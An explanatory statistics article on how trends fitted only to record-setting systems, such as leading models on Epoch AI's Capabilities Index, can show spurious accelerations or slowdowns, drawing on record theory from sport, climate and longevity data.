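# Detecting trend breaks in frontier data: record-setting systems versus all observations

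## What a frontier series is and which question its trend answers

A frontier series is a time series made only of systems that were the best of their kind when they came out, such as the fastest computer or the language model with the top score. Researchers often use such series to judge whether progress in a technology has sped up or slowed down. But the series can steepen even when underlying progress is no faster. If developers start to release more systems, or if the systems start to vary more in quality, the best of them will tend to be better even when the average is not.

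Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, reported that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of AI capability, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The dataset held 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. The trend used only the 17 that scored higher than every earlier model, and just six of those came out before the break. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, had also found a break in April 2024. But its detector also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in synthetic data that contained none. The pace of AI progress may therefore have changed in the spring of 2024, or fitting a trend to so few record-setting models may have created an apparent break, or both.

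### The record rule

Suppose a database holds eight releases from one year, with these invented scores.

| Release | Month | Score | Running maximum | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 101 | 101 | yes |
| B | February | 95 | 101 | no |
| C | April | 104 | 104 | yes |
| D | May | 100 | 104 | no |
| E | July | 90 | 104 | no |
| F | September | 110 | 110 | yes |
| G | October | 88 | 110 | no |
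| H | December | 112 | 112 | yes |

A record is an observation higher than every earlier one; A counts as one because nothing came before it. The running maximum is the highest value seen up to each date, so it stays flat between records. The frontier series here consists of the records A, C, F and H. The full data are all eight releases, and the inclusion rule is the criterion that admitted them to the database. The average score is 100 in both halves of the year, but the frontier series climbs from 101 to 112 because the later releases' scores are more spread out.

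A list of record holders and a running maximum contain the same records but weight them differently. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses both. One version of its data has a single point per record holder, and another carries the best score forward each day, so a record counts for more the longer it stands. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, whereas the median leader since then has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. GPT-4 is therefore one point in the list of record holders but has about seven times the weight of a typical later leader in the daily series.

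Whether a system sets a record also depends on which systems it is compared with. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and non-reasoning models. The 24 September 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is a record holder on the non-reasoning trend with 132.7 points, although OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini had reached 136.6 twelve days earlier.

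### Two slopes and one date

A broken-line fit describes a series by two straight segments that meet at a break date:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

Here y is the score, t the date and T the date of the break. Before T the last term is zero and the line rises at b points a year; after T it rises at b + c. For a given T, ordinary least squares finds the a, b and c that minimize the sum of squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The analyst repeats this for many candidate values of T and keeps the one with the smallest sum.

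This search returns a date whether or not the series has a break. Nor can the best broken line ever fit worse than a straight one, since a straight line is just the case c = 0. A smaller sum of squares is therefore no evidence of a break by itself, and analysts usually turn to the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalise extra parameters:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

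BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

L is the likelihood, roughly how probable the observed data are under the fitted model; k is the number of fitted parameters and n the number of points. A lower AIC or BIC is better. A straight line has two parameters and a broken line four (a, b, c and T). With 17 points, ln n is about 2.8, so the broken line has to reduce the misfit term, −2 ln L, by more than 4 to have the lower AIC and by more than about 5.7 to have the lower BIC. It met both thresholds on Epoch AI's record holders, so it is the better of the two candidates. It may still describe the data poorly, and the comparison is only as sound as the likelihood used.

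### What least squares assumes about the errors

The standard likelihood assumes that the errors (the distances between the points and the true line) average zero at every date, have the same spread throughout, follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to one another. Mild departures from these assumptions often have little effect on the estimated slopes but can badly distort standard errors, AIC and BIC, because the calculation counts 17 related points as 17 independent pieces of evidence.

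Record holders violate the last assumption by construction. Take two successive records with errors e₁ and e₂, separated by a gap of Δt years on a trend of slope b. The later score must exceed the earlier one, so

e₂ > e₁ − b·Δt

If the trend rises 6 points a year, a record set one month after another cannot have an error more than half a point below its predecessor's, because it must score higher. One unusually good system therefore constrains the points that follow it. The errors also don't average zero when measured from the trend of all systems. Systems below that trend seldom set records, so the errors that remain are mostly positive.

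Epoch AI's ten non-reasoning record holders show what such a sequence can look like. GPT-4 scores 3.2 points above the published trend line. The next five, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Gemini 1.5 Pro in September, all score below it. Claude 3 Opus is 2.7 points below, and the gap shrinks with each model after that. The last four all score above the line. Ten unrelated errors would rarely produce this pattern. However, a trend that really curved upwards would also produce it, so we can't tell from the pattern alone whether the errors are related or the trend is curved.

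### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and most are informative for only a few years. Weak models score near zero on hard benchmarks, strong models score near 100% on easy ones, and few models have results on all of them. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 would get nothing right on the research-level mathematics of FrontierMath, and that two recent reasoning models would both get almost everything right on the older WinoGrande test, so neither benchmark alone could cover the period from GPT-2 to those models.

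The index treats each score as the outcome of three unknowns. In the notation of Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b·(C_m − D_b)))

C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can still have very different slopes. To go from an expected 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and about 35 more on the coding test WeirdML.

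Overlapping results connect the benchmarks. If some models have results on tests 1 and 2, and others on tests 2 and 3, then test 2 links the two groups, and the fit can compare models that have no test in common. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by least squares. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Each model now gets a range of plausible values, and its published ECI is the mean of that range. The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. It doesn't use release dates, so the scores don't depend on any assumption about the pace of progress.

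The equation does not fix the scale. Its predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope in the equation. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the record that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026 at 174. A trend's slope in points per year therefore depends on the choice of anchors, but the ratio of two such slopes does not, because other anchors would multiply both by the same factor. The ratio still depends on the logistic curve. A curve of another shape could stretch the upper part of the scale relative to the lower, which would make a steady trend appear to bend.

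A model currently needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, after Epoch AI has rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and faulty questions. If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, only the highest counts, so the data already reflect each model's best results. The regular index excludes models from before 2023. For the analysis with 17 record holders, Epoch AI included earlier models and required only three scores for them, though every model on the frontier had at least four.

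One joint fit produces all the scores, so new results also change old scores, occasionally by enough to change which models hold records. In the data for the September 2026 update, Claude Fable 5 is a record holder, with 162.5 points to 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In the table that accompanies Epoch AI's note on GPT-4's long lead, Fable 5 is not a record holder, with 161.0 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3. The uncertainty intervals are several points wide in both tables.

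### Three questions about speed

A trend through record holders describes how fast the best available system improves. This rate is easily confused with two others: how fast strong systems in general improve, and how fast the typical release does. A natural measure for strong systems is the score that 90% of releases fall below, and for the typical release it is the median. The release table in Epoch AI's September 2026 update, grouped by calendar year, gives a rough idea of all three.

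| Year | Releases | Best score | 90th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 126.2 | 118.2 | 104.4 |
| 2024 | 62 | 142.7 | 132.5 | 122.5 |
| 2025 | 60 | 155.1 | 150.0 | 142.1 |

Three measures of the same releases show different trends. The best score gained 16.5 points from 2023 to 2024 and 12.4 the year after, which looks like a slowdown. The 90th percentile gained 14.3 and then 17.5, which looks like a speed-up. The median gained 18.1 and then 19.6, which is close to steady.

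Three yearly values are too few to date a break, and the best-score figures are sensitive to release dates. OpenAI's o1, the top model of 2024, came out on 17 December. If it had come out in January instead, the best score of 2024 would have been o1-mini's 136.6, and the gains would have been about 10 and then 18 points, an acceleration instead of a slowdown. The 90th percentile for 2024 would have dropped by 1.5 points and the median by less than 0.1.

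The arrival of reasoning models shows how the three trends can bend at different times. Epoch AI classifies only three of the 62 releases in 2024 as reasoning models. That is far too few to shift the median, but they raised the best score from 130.0 to 142.7 between September and December. From March 2025 on, Epoch AI classifies every new model as a reasoning model. If the reasoning method itself raised capability, we would expect the frontier to bend in late 2024 and the typical release to follow some months later. A method used by only one or two leading laboratories might never affect the median.

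Someone who worries about the most dangerous thing any model can do, such as a regulator or a laboratory's own safety team, cares about the best available system. Anthropic used its own version of the index in safety-policy evaluations of its Claude Mythos Preview model, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The running maximum suits this purpose. If the top score climbs faster only because more companies release more models, a given capability still arrives sooner. But anyone using the same slope as evidence that research has become more productive must first remove the effects of the number of releases and their spread.

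For people who can only use models with downloadable weights, the relevant frontier is the best of those models. According to Epoch AI, this frontier has trailed the frontier of closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026.

The trend in strong systems is useful to a buyer choosing among several suppliers, or to an analyst who wants to know whether the leading developers as a group, not just one of them, have changed pace. The typical release matters to people who study how capability spreads, but the ECI is less suited to measuring it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes a particular focus on models that might plausibly be at the frontier. The 2024 data include six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, all dated 18 September, with scores from 87 to 119, while nothing in the 2025 data scores below 127. Developers kept releasing small models in 2025, but the index includes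 few of them, so part of the rise in the median probably reflects which models people chose to test.

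## How keeping only record holders changes the slope

Suppose a technology makes no progress, and the quality of each new release is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. The frontier series still rises. The first release is a record by definition, the second beats it half the time, and release n sets a record with probability 1/n, whatever the shape of the distribution. This is because each of the n releases so far is equally likely to be the best, and release n is a record exactly when it is the best. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, call this the stick-shuffling argument: if you shuffle n sticks of different lengths, the last one is the longest with probability 1/n.

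Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of records. For 100 releases it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, and for 100,000 releases it is only about 12. The standard deviation for 100 releases is 1.9, so chance alone could easily produce as few as two records or as many as eight.

How far the running maximum rises depends on the shape of the quality distribution. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 10 releases is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. *Modelling record times in sport with extreme value methods* (2016) points out that a series of athletics records has a trend even when the underlying performances have none. An upward slope in a frontier series is therefore evidence of progress only if it is steeper than the slope that keeping only records would produce by itself.

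Without progress, records also become rarer. A record set at release j still stands after release k with probability j/k, the chance that the best of the first k releases was among the first j. A record set at release 20 therefore has a 50% chance of still standing after release 40, and one set at release 200 has the same chance of still standing after release 400. The average wait for the next record is infinite (Wergen 2012, *Records in stochastic processes*), because a few waits are so long that the average never converges.

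All this assumes that no two releases tie. Rounding scores creates ties, and if a tie doesn't count as a new record, rounding removes some records. According to a formula in Wergen's review, if quality is exponentially distributed, rounding to whole multiples of the mean removes over a third of records in the long run.

### Adding steady progress

The linear drift model adds a constant amount of progress per release:

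X_n = Y_n + c·n

X_n is the score of release n, c is the drift, and the Y_n, which this section calls the noise, are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Ballerini and Resnick (1987) worked out how often records fall under such a trend and how high they are, and illustrated the results with 400- and 800-metre races.

For most kinds of noise the record rate has no simple formula. It does for the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail that often approximates the largest of many draws. With scale 1, its mean is 0.58, its standard deviation is 1.28, and the probability of a value below y is

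F(y) = exp(−e^(−y))

For this function, adding a to y is the same as raising F to a power: F(y + a) = F(y)^(e^(−a)).

Release n sets a record if it beats every earlier release. The release i places before it had i·c less drift, so its noise must be below Y_n + i·c. If Y_n equals y, the probability that all the earlier releases fall short is

F(y + c) · F(y + 2c) · … · F(y + (n−1)c) = F(y)^S

where S = e^(−c) + e^(−2c) + … + e^(−(n−1)c). It remains to average over y. The quantity F(Y_n) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the average of u^S for a uniform u is 1/(1 + S). The record rate is therefore

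p_n = 1/(1 + S) = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc))

Franke and colleagues give this formula. As c approaches zero, it reduces to 1/n. With any positive drift, it levels off at 1 − e^(−c) as n grows, instead of falling to zero.

The height of the running maximum follows from the same property. The probability that all n releases score below x is

exp(−W_n·e^(−x)), where W_n = e^c + e^(2c) + … + e^(nc)

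That is again a Gumbel distribution of scale 1, moved up by ln W_n. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states the general result. On average, then, the running maximum rises at step n by ln W_n − ln W_(n−1), which is −ln(W_(n−1)/W_n). The last term of W_n is e^(nc), and its share of the whole sum is exactly p_n, so W_(n−1)/W_n = 1 − p_n. Hence

expected rise at step n = −ln(1 − p_n)

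As n grows, p_n approaches 1 − e^(−c), and the expected rise approaches c. The table compares a drift of 0.1 with no drift.

| Release n | Record rate, c = 0 | Expected rise, c = 0 | Record rate, c = 0.1 | Expected rise, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

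The true rate of progress is a constant 0.1 per release. At release 2, the running maximum rises more than seven times as fast, and nearly all of that rise would occur even without progress. By release 50, it rises at the true rate. A straight line fitted to the expected running maximum has a slope of 0.15 over the first 30 releases, 50% above the true rate, and 0.107 over the first 100.

Someone who saw only the frontier series could easily conclude that progress had slowed, even though nothing about the technology had changed. A broken-line fit would tend to put a steep segment before a shallow one. *Modelling Record Times in Sport with Extreme Value Methods* shows a comparable gap in real data from the women's 1500 and 3000 metres, where the records improved faster from 1972 to 1992 than the average trend in each year's best time.

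These are averages over many possible histories. In any one history, the running maximum moves in jumps. With c = 0.1, after the early phase, about one release in 10.5 sets a record, and it beats the previous record by about 1.05 on average.

### How many early releases to discard

The early excess occurs because the best release so far pulls ahead of the typical new release as more releases come out. After one release, the running maximum is just that release, so its average lead is zero. With Gumbel noise, the average lead at release n is −ln p_n. For c = 0.1, it grows to 1.89 at release 10 and 2.30 at release 30, and levels off at 2.35. The running maximum rises faster than the underlying trend until the lead levels off, and then rises at the same rate.

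If drift, spread and release rate are all constant, the long-run slope of the running maximum matches the typical system's rate of progress. The running maximum is higher than the typical system's level because it tracks the best system, but an analyst who only wants the rate of progress can still use its slope. If the release rate or the spread changes, the record's lead over the typical system also changes, and the slope is wrong while the lead is changing.

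For Gumbel noise with scale 1, the slope at release n exceeds the underlying trend's slope, c, by a fraction of roughly 1/(e^(nc) − 1). This excess falls to about 5% when nc reaches 3 and to 1% when nc reaches about 4.6. If the noise has scale s, c/s replaces c in the formula. A workable rule is therefore to leave out the first 3s/c releases, by which point the underlying trend has risen by three scale units, or about 2.3 standard deviations of the noise. With c = 0.1 and s = 1, that means leaving out 30 releases.

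The early releases left out of the regression must still be used to decide which later releases are records. If an analyst deletes them entirely and restarts the running maximum at release 31, that release becomes a record by definition and the start-up phase begins again.

In the yearly ECI figures from the previous section, the 90th percentile was 8 to 10 points above the median in 2024 and 2025, which for Gumbel noise would mean a scale of 4 to 5 points. The median rose by about 19 points a year, with some 60 releases a year, or about 0.3 points per release. At that rate, the median takes 40 to 50 releases, or eight to ten months, to rise by three scale units. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because some of the spread within a year is really progress during that year, and the index does not sample all releases evenly.

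Start-up bias normally makes a later acceleration harder to see, so it can't by itself explain the one Epoch AI reported. But the bias works in this direction only if the first systems in the series are typical for their time. If a database begins with an exceptionally strong system, the running maximum starts too far above the trend and stays flat until the trend catches up, which makes the early slope too shallow.

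Some series remain in the start-up phase throughout. Wergen, Hense and Krug (2012), in *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures*, applied the linear drift model to monthly mean temperatures from 1,217 US weather stations between 1960 and 2010. The drift was about 0.01 standard deviations a year, or only half a standard deviation over the 50 years. The model still predicted the number of records well. In 2000–2010 the stations had 1.52 times as many heat records as expected in a stable climate, and the model predicted 1.44 ± 0.13.

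The same study had less success modeling the heights of the records than their counts. In European daily data for 1980–2010, the average record temperatures over the whole year did not match the model with Gaussian noise. The match was much closer in July and August, when daily temperatures were nearly Gaussian, than in January and February, when their distribution was skewed. Heights matter more than counts for a frontier slope, which is fitted through record heights, and predicting them seems to depend more on assuming the right noise distribution.

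### Gaussian, bounded and heavy-tailed noise

The Gumbel distribution is a convenient assumption, and nobody knows the true distribution of model quality around its trend. The main results also hold for other noise distributions, but the length of the start-up phase can vary greatly depending on which one is used.

The record holder's lead over the trend settles fastest when the noise is bounded. If the noise always lies within a band of width w and the trend rises by c per release, each release beats everything that came out more than w/c releases before it, so only recent systems compete for the record. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, but its tail thins out faster than the Gumbel tail, which also helps new releases overtake old ones. With a power-law tail, where the chance of exceeding x falls only as 1/x^μ, a single outlier can stay ahead for a very long time.

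*Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables* (Wergen, Franke and Krug, 2011) gives the rate at which the start-up phase lengthens as drift becomes small. The middle column of this table applies the paper's formulas to drift cut to a quarter, and the last column reports the paper's findings on whether one record makes another more likely at the next release.

| Noise | Start-up phase when drift falls to a quarter | Two records in a row, compared with independent events |
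|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 times as long | rarer |
| Gaussian | slightly less than 4 times as long | rarer |
| Gumbel | 4 times as long | equally common |
| Power law, μ = 3 | 8 times as long | more common |
| Power law, μ = 2 | 16 times as long | more common |

*Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model* (Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues, 2020) proves that with upward drift, the long-run record rate is positive if the noise has a finite average in its right tail, and zero if it does not. A power law with μ = 1 has a tail just heavy enough to make that average infinite. With scale 1 and a drift of 1 per release, the chance that release 1,000 is a record is 0.7%, compared with 63% for Gumbel noise with the same scale and drift. Tails this heavy seem implausible for an index like the ECI, but they might fairly describe a quantity such as training compute on its raw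 scale, where systems can differ by factors of thousands. Taking logarithms first usually makes such tails lighter.

Gumbel noise also has the special property that whether release n sets a record is independent of the value of the running maximum after that release. *A\* Sampling* (2014), a paper on drawing random samples by computer, states this fact in another form: the largest of several shifted Gumbel draws has the same distribution regardless of which draw is largest.

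Borovkov and Pfeifer, in *On Record Indices and Record Times*, identified the condition behind this. For continuous noise, the independence holds only if the distribution functions of all the releases are powers of a single function. Without drift they are all the same function, so any continuous noise will do. With drift, the function for release n is F(x − cn), so moving the curve sideways must have the same effect as raising it to a power. This requires −ln F to shrink by the same factor over every interval of length c. If that is to be true for every possible drift, −ln F has to be an exponential, and F is then a Gumbel distribution. (A power of F is also the distribution of the best of several draws, which is why a growing number of attempts can look like drift.)

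Because of this independence, record holders are a fair sample of the running maximum, so at any date the two have the same average height. With other noise distributions the averages differ, and which is higher depends on the distribution's tail.

If the noise is Gaussian or bounded, an unusually high running maximum probably came from the newest release, because older releases had lower means and their thin tails rarely reach far above the current trend. The running maximum is therefore unusually high on dates when a record is set. The next release then has to beat a higher score, so two records in a row are rarer than they would be if records were independent.

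With a power-law tail, an extreme score could have come from almost any release, old or new, so a very high running maximum is usually an old record that nothing has beaten yet. New records tend to occur when the running maximum is low for its date, so another record is likely to follow. In simulations by Wergen, Franke and Krug with μ = 2 and a drift of 0.05, two records in a row were about three times as common as they would be if records were independent.

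In the long run, keeping only record holders shifts the level of a fitted line but not its slope. But an analyst who models the records explicitly has to choose a noise distribution. Feuerverger and Hall (1996), in *On distribution-free inference for record-value data with trend*, showed that maximum likelihood estimates from records with a linear trend are quite sensitive to this choice. The wrong distribution can bias the intercept no matter how much data there is, and the slope estimate can converge more slowly than the theoretical rate. Feuerverger and Hall proposed estimating the noise distribution from the records themselves.

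### Record dates or a daily series

The daily running maximum steps up each time a system joins the list of record holders. In a long series with constant conditions, a line fitted to either the list or the running maximum has the right slope, but the two have different weaknesses.

The list gives too much weight to the start-up phase. With Gumbel noise and c = 0.1, the first 100 releases contain about 12 records on average, and more than three of those fall among the first ten releases. The first tenth of the series therefore supplies over a quarter of the points, and its slope is the most inflated. This bias is smaller in the daily series, which weights the first ten releases only by the time they cover.

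The list also breaks the least-squares assumption that the dates of the points are given, because the date of the next record depends on the height of the last one. With Gumbel noise of scale 1, the next release has a 31% chance of beating a record one unit above the peak of that release's distribution, and a 2% chance of beating a record four units above it. A lucky system therefore delays the next point and raises its minimum height.

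The daily series has the opposite problem of too many points. The extra points only copy old ones, so software that treats each day as a separate observation will greatly overstate the evidence. Suppose that a broken line reduces the sum of squared errors by 10% compared with a straight one. With 17 points, that lowers the misfit term −2 ln L by 1.8, which is less than the 4 needed for the broken line to have the better AIC. With four years of daily values, the same 10% lowers it by about 154, and the broken line has the better AIC by a wide margin.

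Successive values of the running maximum remain correlated even when you use one value per release instead of one per day. After the start-up phase, with Gumbel noise and c = 0.1, the running maximum's deviation from its trend has a correlation of 0.94 with its value one release later, 0.53 ten releases later and 0.12 thirty releases later. Under the usual correction for correlated data, about 29 successive values give as much information about the average level as one independent value, so a thousand releases are equivalent to about 34 independent observations. When the drift is slower, each record stands longer and the correlation is stronger.

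The correlation has a regular structure. *On records and related processes for sequences with trends* (Borovkov, 1999) derives the limiting distributions of the gaps between records and of the margins by which each record beats the previous one. In a long series with constant drift, the sequence of records settles into a stable random pattern, so an analyst can simulate it to find out how much a fitted slope varies by chance.

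A list of record holders doesn't show how much time has passed since the last record. In the previous section's eight invented releases, the records were 101 in January, 104 in April, 110 in September and 112 in December. A line through these four record holders rises by 1.03 points a month, and so does a line through the twelve monthly values of the running maximum. If new systems keep coming out for another six months and none of them beats 112, the list of record holders and its slope stay the same, but the running maximum gains six more values of 112 and its slope drops to 0.79.

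*Modelling Record Times in Sport with Extreme Value Methods* points out that a failure to set a record is informative because it puts an upper limit on the new performance. Statisticians call such an observation censored. A period without a new record is stronger evidence of a slowdown when it contains more attempts, so six months in which thirty systems fell short are much stronger evidence than six months in which only two did. Anyone who can keep only the record holders should therefore also note the date data collection ended and, if possible, how many eligible systems came out after each record.

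## Telling a real break from one the record rule creates

Even after start-up bias has faded, a change in the release rate or in the spread of system performance can cause a break in the frontier trend while average progress continues at the same rate.

### More releases

Suppose the average system improves by b points a year and λ systems come out each year. Suppose also that scores scatter around this trend with an exponential-type upper tail of scale β, as Gumbel noise of scale β does, so that every extra β points makes a score about 2.7 times rarer. Then about λ·e^(−x/β) systems a year score more than x points above the trend.

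Systems released u years ago started from a trend b·u points lower, so fewer of them exceed a given score today. Adding up all past releases, the expected number that score more than x points above today's trend is

λ·e^(−x/β) · β/b

The best system typically lies where this expected number is 1, which gives the frontier a lead of

x = β ln(λβ/b)

With Gumbel noise, the running maximum leads the average system by 12 points on average when the release rate λ is 50, the trend slope b is 10 and the noise scale β is 4. While these parameters stay constant, the average lead does too, so the frontier rises at rate b.

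Now let the release rate grow continuously at rate g, so that u years ago it was only λ·e^(−gu). The factor β/b becomes β/(b + βg), and the lead becomes β ln(λβ/(b + βg)). Since ln λ now rises by g every year, the lead rises by βg, and

frontier slope = b + βg

If releases go from a constant rate to doubling every year, g is ln 2, or 0.69. With b = 10 and β = 4, the frontier slope then climbs from 10 to about 12.8 points a year, reaching 12.1 within six months. A broken-line fit might well find this bend, although the average system improves no faster than before. But for release growth alone to double the frontier slope in this example, releases would have to multiply twelvefold every year.

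A one-off doubling of the release rate raises the frontier by β ln 2 (about 0.69β), which is 2.8 points here. More than three quarters of that gain occurs within six months, and the slope then returns to 10. If the series ends soon after the doubling, this temporary steepening is easy to mistake for a lasting acceleration.

These formulas depend on the tail of the noise distribution. With Gaussian noise, β roughly equals the variance divided by the frontier's lead, so β shrinks as the lead grows, and each further doubling of releases adds less to the lead.

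The idea that growing numbers produce records is an old one. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, describes a model that Yang proposed in 1975 to explain why Olympic records fall so often. If N_n athletes compete at the nth Games and none of them improves on earlier generations, the chance of a record is

N_n / (N_1 + N_2 + … + N_n)

by the stick-shuffling argument. If the number of athletes grows by a factor a between Games, this chance levels off at 1 − 1/a. Yang estimated a at about 1.08, which gives a record at only about 7% of Games. That was too few to explain the observed frequency, and the result prompted Ballerini and Resnick's work on linear drift.

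In *On the Records*, Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017) tested the growing-population model's prediction that waits between records follow an exponential distribution. They rejected it for about 35% of 171 record series from sport, games, biology and technology. They also point out that steady improvement and a growing field can be hard to tell apart from records alone. With Gumbel noise of scale β, they are impossible to tell apart from each year's best score, because the best of N draws has the same distribution as a single draw raised by β ln N. A field that grows at rate g therefore produces the same yearly bests as a field of constant size that improves by βg a year. The full data separate the two, since the average score rises only if the field is improving.

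### When extra releases count as progress

Whether the extra βg is an artefact depends on where the releases come from. If ten new laboratories each train their own model, the faster rise is real, but it lasts only as long as the number of releases keeps growing. Anyone who extrapolates the rise is also assuming, perhaps without noticing, that this growth will continue.

The bend is an artefact if it appears only because the database started to cover more of the systems that already existed. In that case, the analyst can see more systems, but nobody's best system has changed.

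Several versions of one model tend to have similar scores, so ten versions add much less to the frontier than ten independent attempts would. Small models that have no chance of setting a record add nothing. The g in the formula should therefore be the growth rate of serious, separate attempts at the frontier, which may be far below the growth rate of all releases.

### Wider spread

A wider spread can raise the frontier substantially even if the average stays on its trend. With 50 releases a year and a trend of 10 points a year, raising the spread β from 4 to 6 increases the frontier's lead over the average from 12.0 to 20.4 points. At least 7 of the roughly 8 extra points appear within the first year. With β still at 4, the release rate would have to rise about eightfold to produce the same gain.

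Krug calculated how a steadily widening spread affects the number of records when there is no trend, and found that the effect depends strongly on the tail of the distribution. With a power-law tail, widening multiplies the long-run number of records by a constant. With an exponential tail, the number grows like the square of ln n instead of ln n, and with uniform noise it grows like the square root of n.

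A wider spread often reflects a real change at the frontier. If two leading laboratories find a better method and the others don't, the spread widens because the best systems are improving faster. If developers start to release cheap small models alongside their best ones, the spread of the whole database also widens, but only downwards, and the frontier doesn't move. It's therefore better to estimate β from the upper tail than from the standard deviation of all releases. In an exponential tail, the 90th percentile lies 0.69β above the 80th, so dividing the distance between them by 0.69 gives a rough estimate of β.

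### One exceptional early system

If a frontier normally rises by a steady 10 points a year, but the series opens with a system 10 points above it, the running maximum stays flat for a year, until ordinary progress catches up, and then rises at 10 points a year. A line fitted to the daily values of the first two years has a slope of 5, and a line fitted to any later period has a slope of 10. The rate of progress seems to have doubled, although only the first release was unusual.

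Such a start takes only moderate luck. With Gumbel noise of scale 4, the running maximum is 10 or more points above its average level on about 4.5% of dates. GPT-4's long lead on the ECI may be an example.

An outlier in the middle of a series has the opposite effect. It looks like a slowdown, because it raises the end of the early segment and a flat stretch follows. In both cases the other releases from the same months stay on trend, so the full data show that only one system was unusual. Removing the outlier and refitting is another useful check, but it can't prove a break false, because removing one influential point from a series of 15 or 20 records can also hide a real break.

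### Noise in the scores

The spread described so far comes from real differences between systems. Measurement error adds to it, and scores that are too high are more likely to set records than scores that are too low.

If true quality and measurement error are both normally distributed, the share of a record holder's lead over the average system that comes from error is, on average, the same as error's share of the total variance. If true quality has a standard deviation of 5 points around the trend and error has a standard deviation of 2, that share is 4/29, or 14%. A record holder 12 points above the average system would then be overrated by about 1.7 points on average.

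Developers can add to this bias by testing many variants and publishing the best result. If a laboratory tests ten equally good variants on a benchmark with an error of 1.5 points, the best result will be about 2.3 points too high on average. If the variants differ in quality, choosing the best one also brings a real gain, and only the part due to error is bias. A constant bias shifts the level of the frontier without changing its slope. It creates a bend only when testing habits change, for instance if developers go from testing one variant to testing ten over a couple of years. Retesting the record holders reveals the bias, because the new errors don't depend on which systems set records.

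Rare gross errors can do more damage than routine noise. Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2019), in *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, warn that records of ages above 105 are often wrong. Lenart, Aburto and colleagues, in *The Human Longevity Record May Hold for Decades*, calculate that a person aged 110 has about a 1 in 5,600 chance of living past 122.45 if the annual risk of death is 50%. If one age in 1,000 on a list of such people were overstated by ten years, an entry above 122.45 would be as likely to be an error as a true age.

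### A real slowdown shows up late

A running maximum can't fall, so the first sign of a slowdown is a lack of new records. In the example with b = 10 and β = 4, a new record is set 2.5 times a year on average and beats the old one by 4 points. Suppose progress now stops, so new systems are only as good on average as today's.

Because older releases started from a lower trend, all past releases together are as likely to hold the record as β/b = 0.4 years' worth of releases at today's level. If the trend stops completely, a year later there have been 1.4 years' worth, and the chance that a release from before the stop still holds the record is 0.4/1.4, or 29%. There is therefore a 71% chance of a new record within that year. On average, the frontier rises by another 5 points in that year and about 2 in the next, so it appears to slow gradually rather than halt.

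Two years of normal progress would bring five records on average, and two years of standstill would bring 1.8. An analyst who declares a break when at most one record has appeared in two years would be wrong 4% of the time under normal progress. The same rule would detect a complete stop only 47% of the time, and a halving of the pace only 18%. A permanently higher release rate wouldn't make breaks easier to detect, because it also raises the score that new systems have to beat.

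A break shows up much sooner in the full data than in the records. With 50 releases a year, if progress stopped completely, the 25 releases in the second half of the first year would average 7.5 points below the old trend. The standard error would be about 1 point if the old trend is well known and the scores are independent. If the pace only halved, the same releases would average 3.75 points below the trend.

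In the New York City Marathon, the record stayed nearly flat for decades while the times of other top finishers changed. Berdahl and colleagues report that the course record fell by 15% in its first five years and by only another 5% over the next 40. The times of the top 100 finishers improved quickly and bunched together until the early 1980s, but after 1983 they became slower on average and more spread out.

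### The dispute over the human lifespan

Dong, Milholland and Vijg (2016), in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan*, studied the age of the oldest person to die each year in France, Japan, the UK and the US. Their data, from the International Database on Longevity, covered 534 supercentenarians (people who had reached 110) between 1968 and 2006. A yearly maximum can fall, unlike a running maximum, but the number of observations, their spread and outliers affect both in much the same way.

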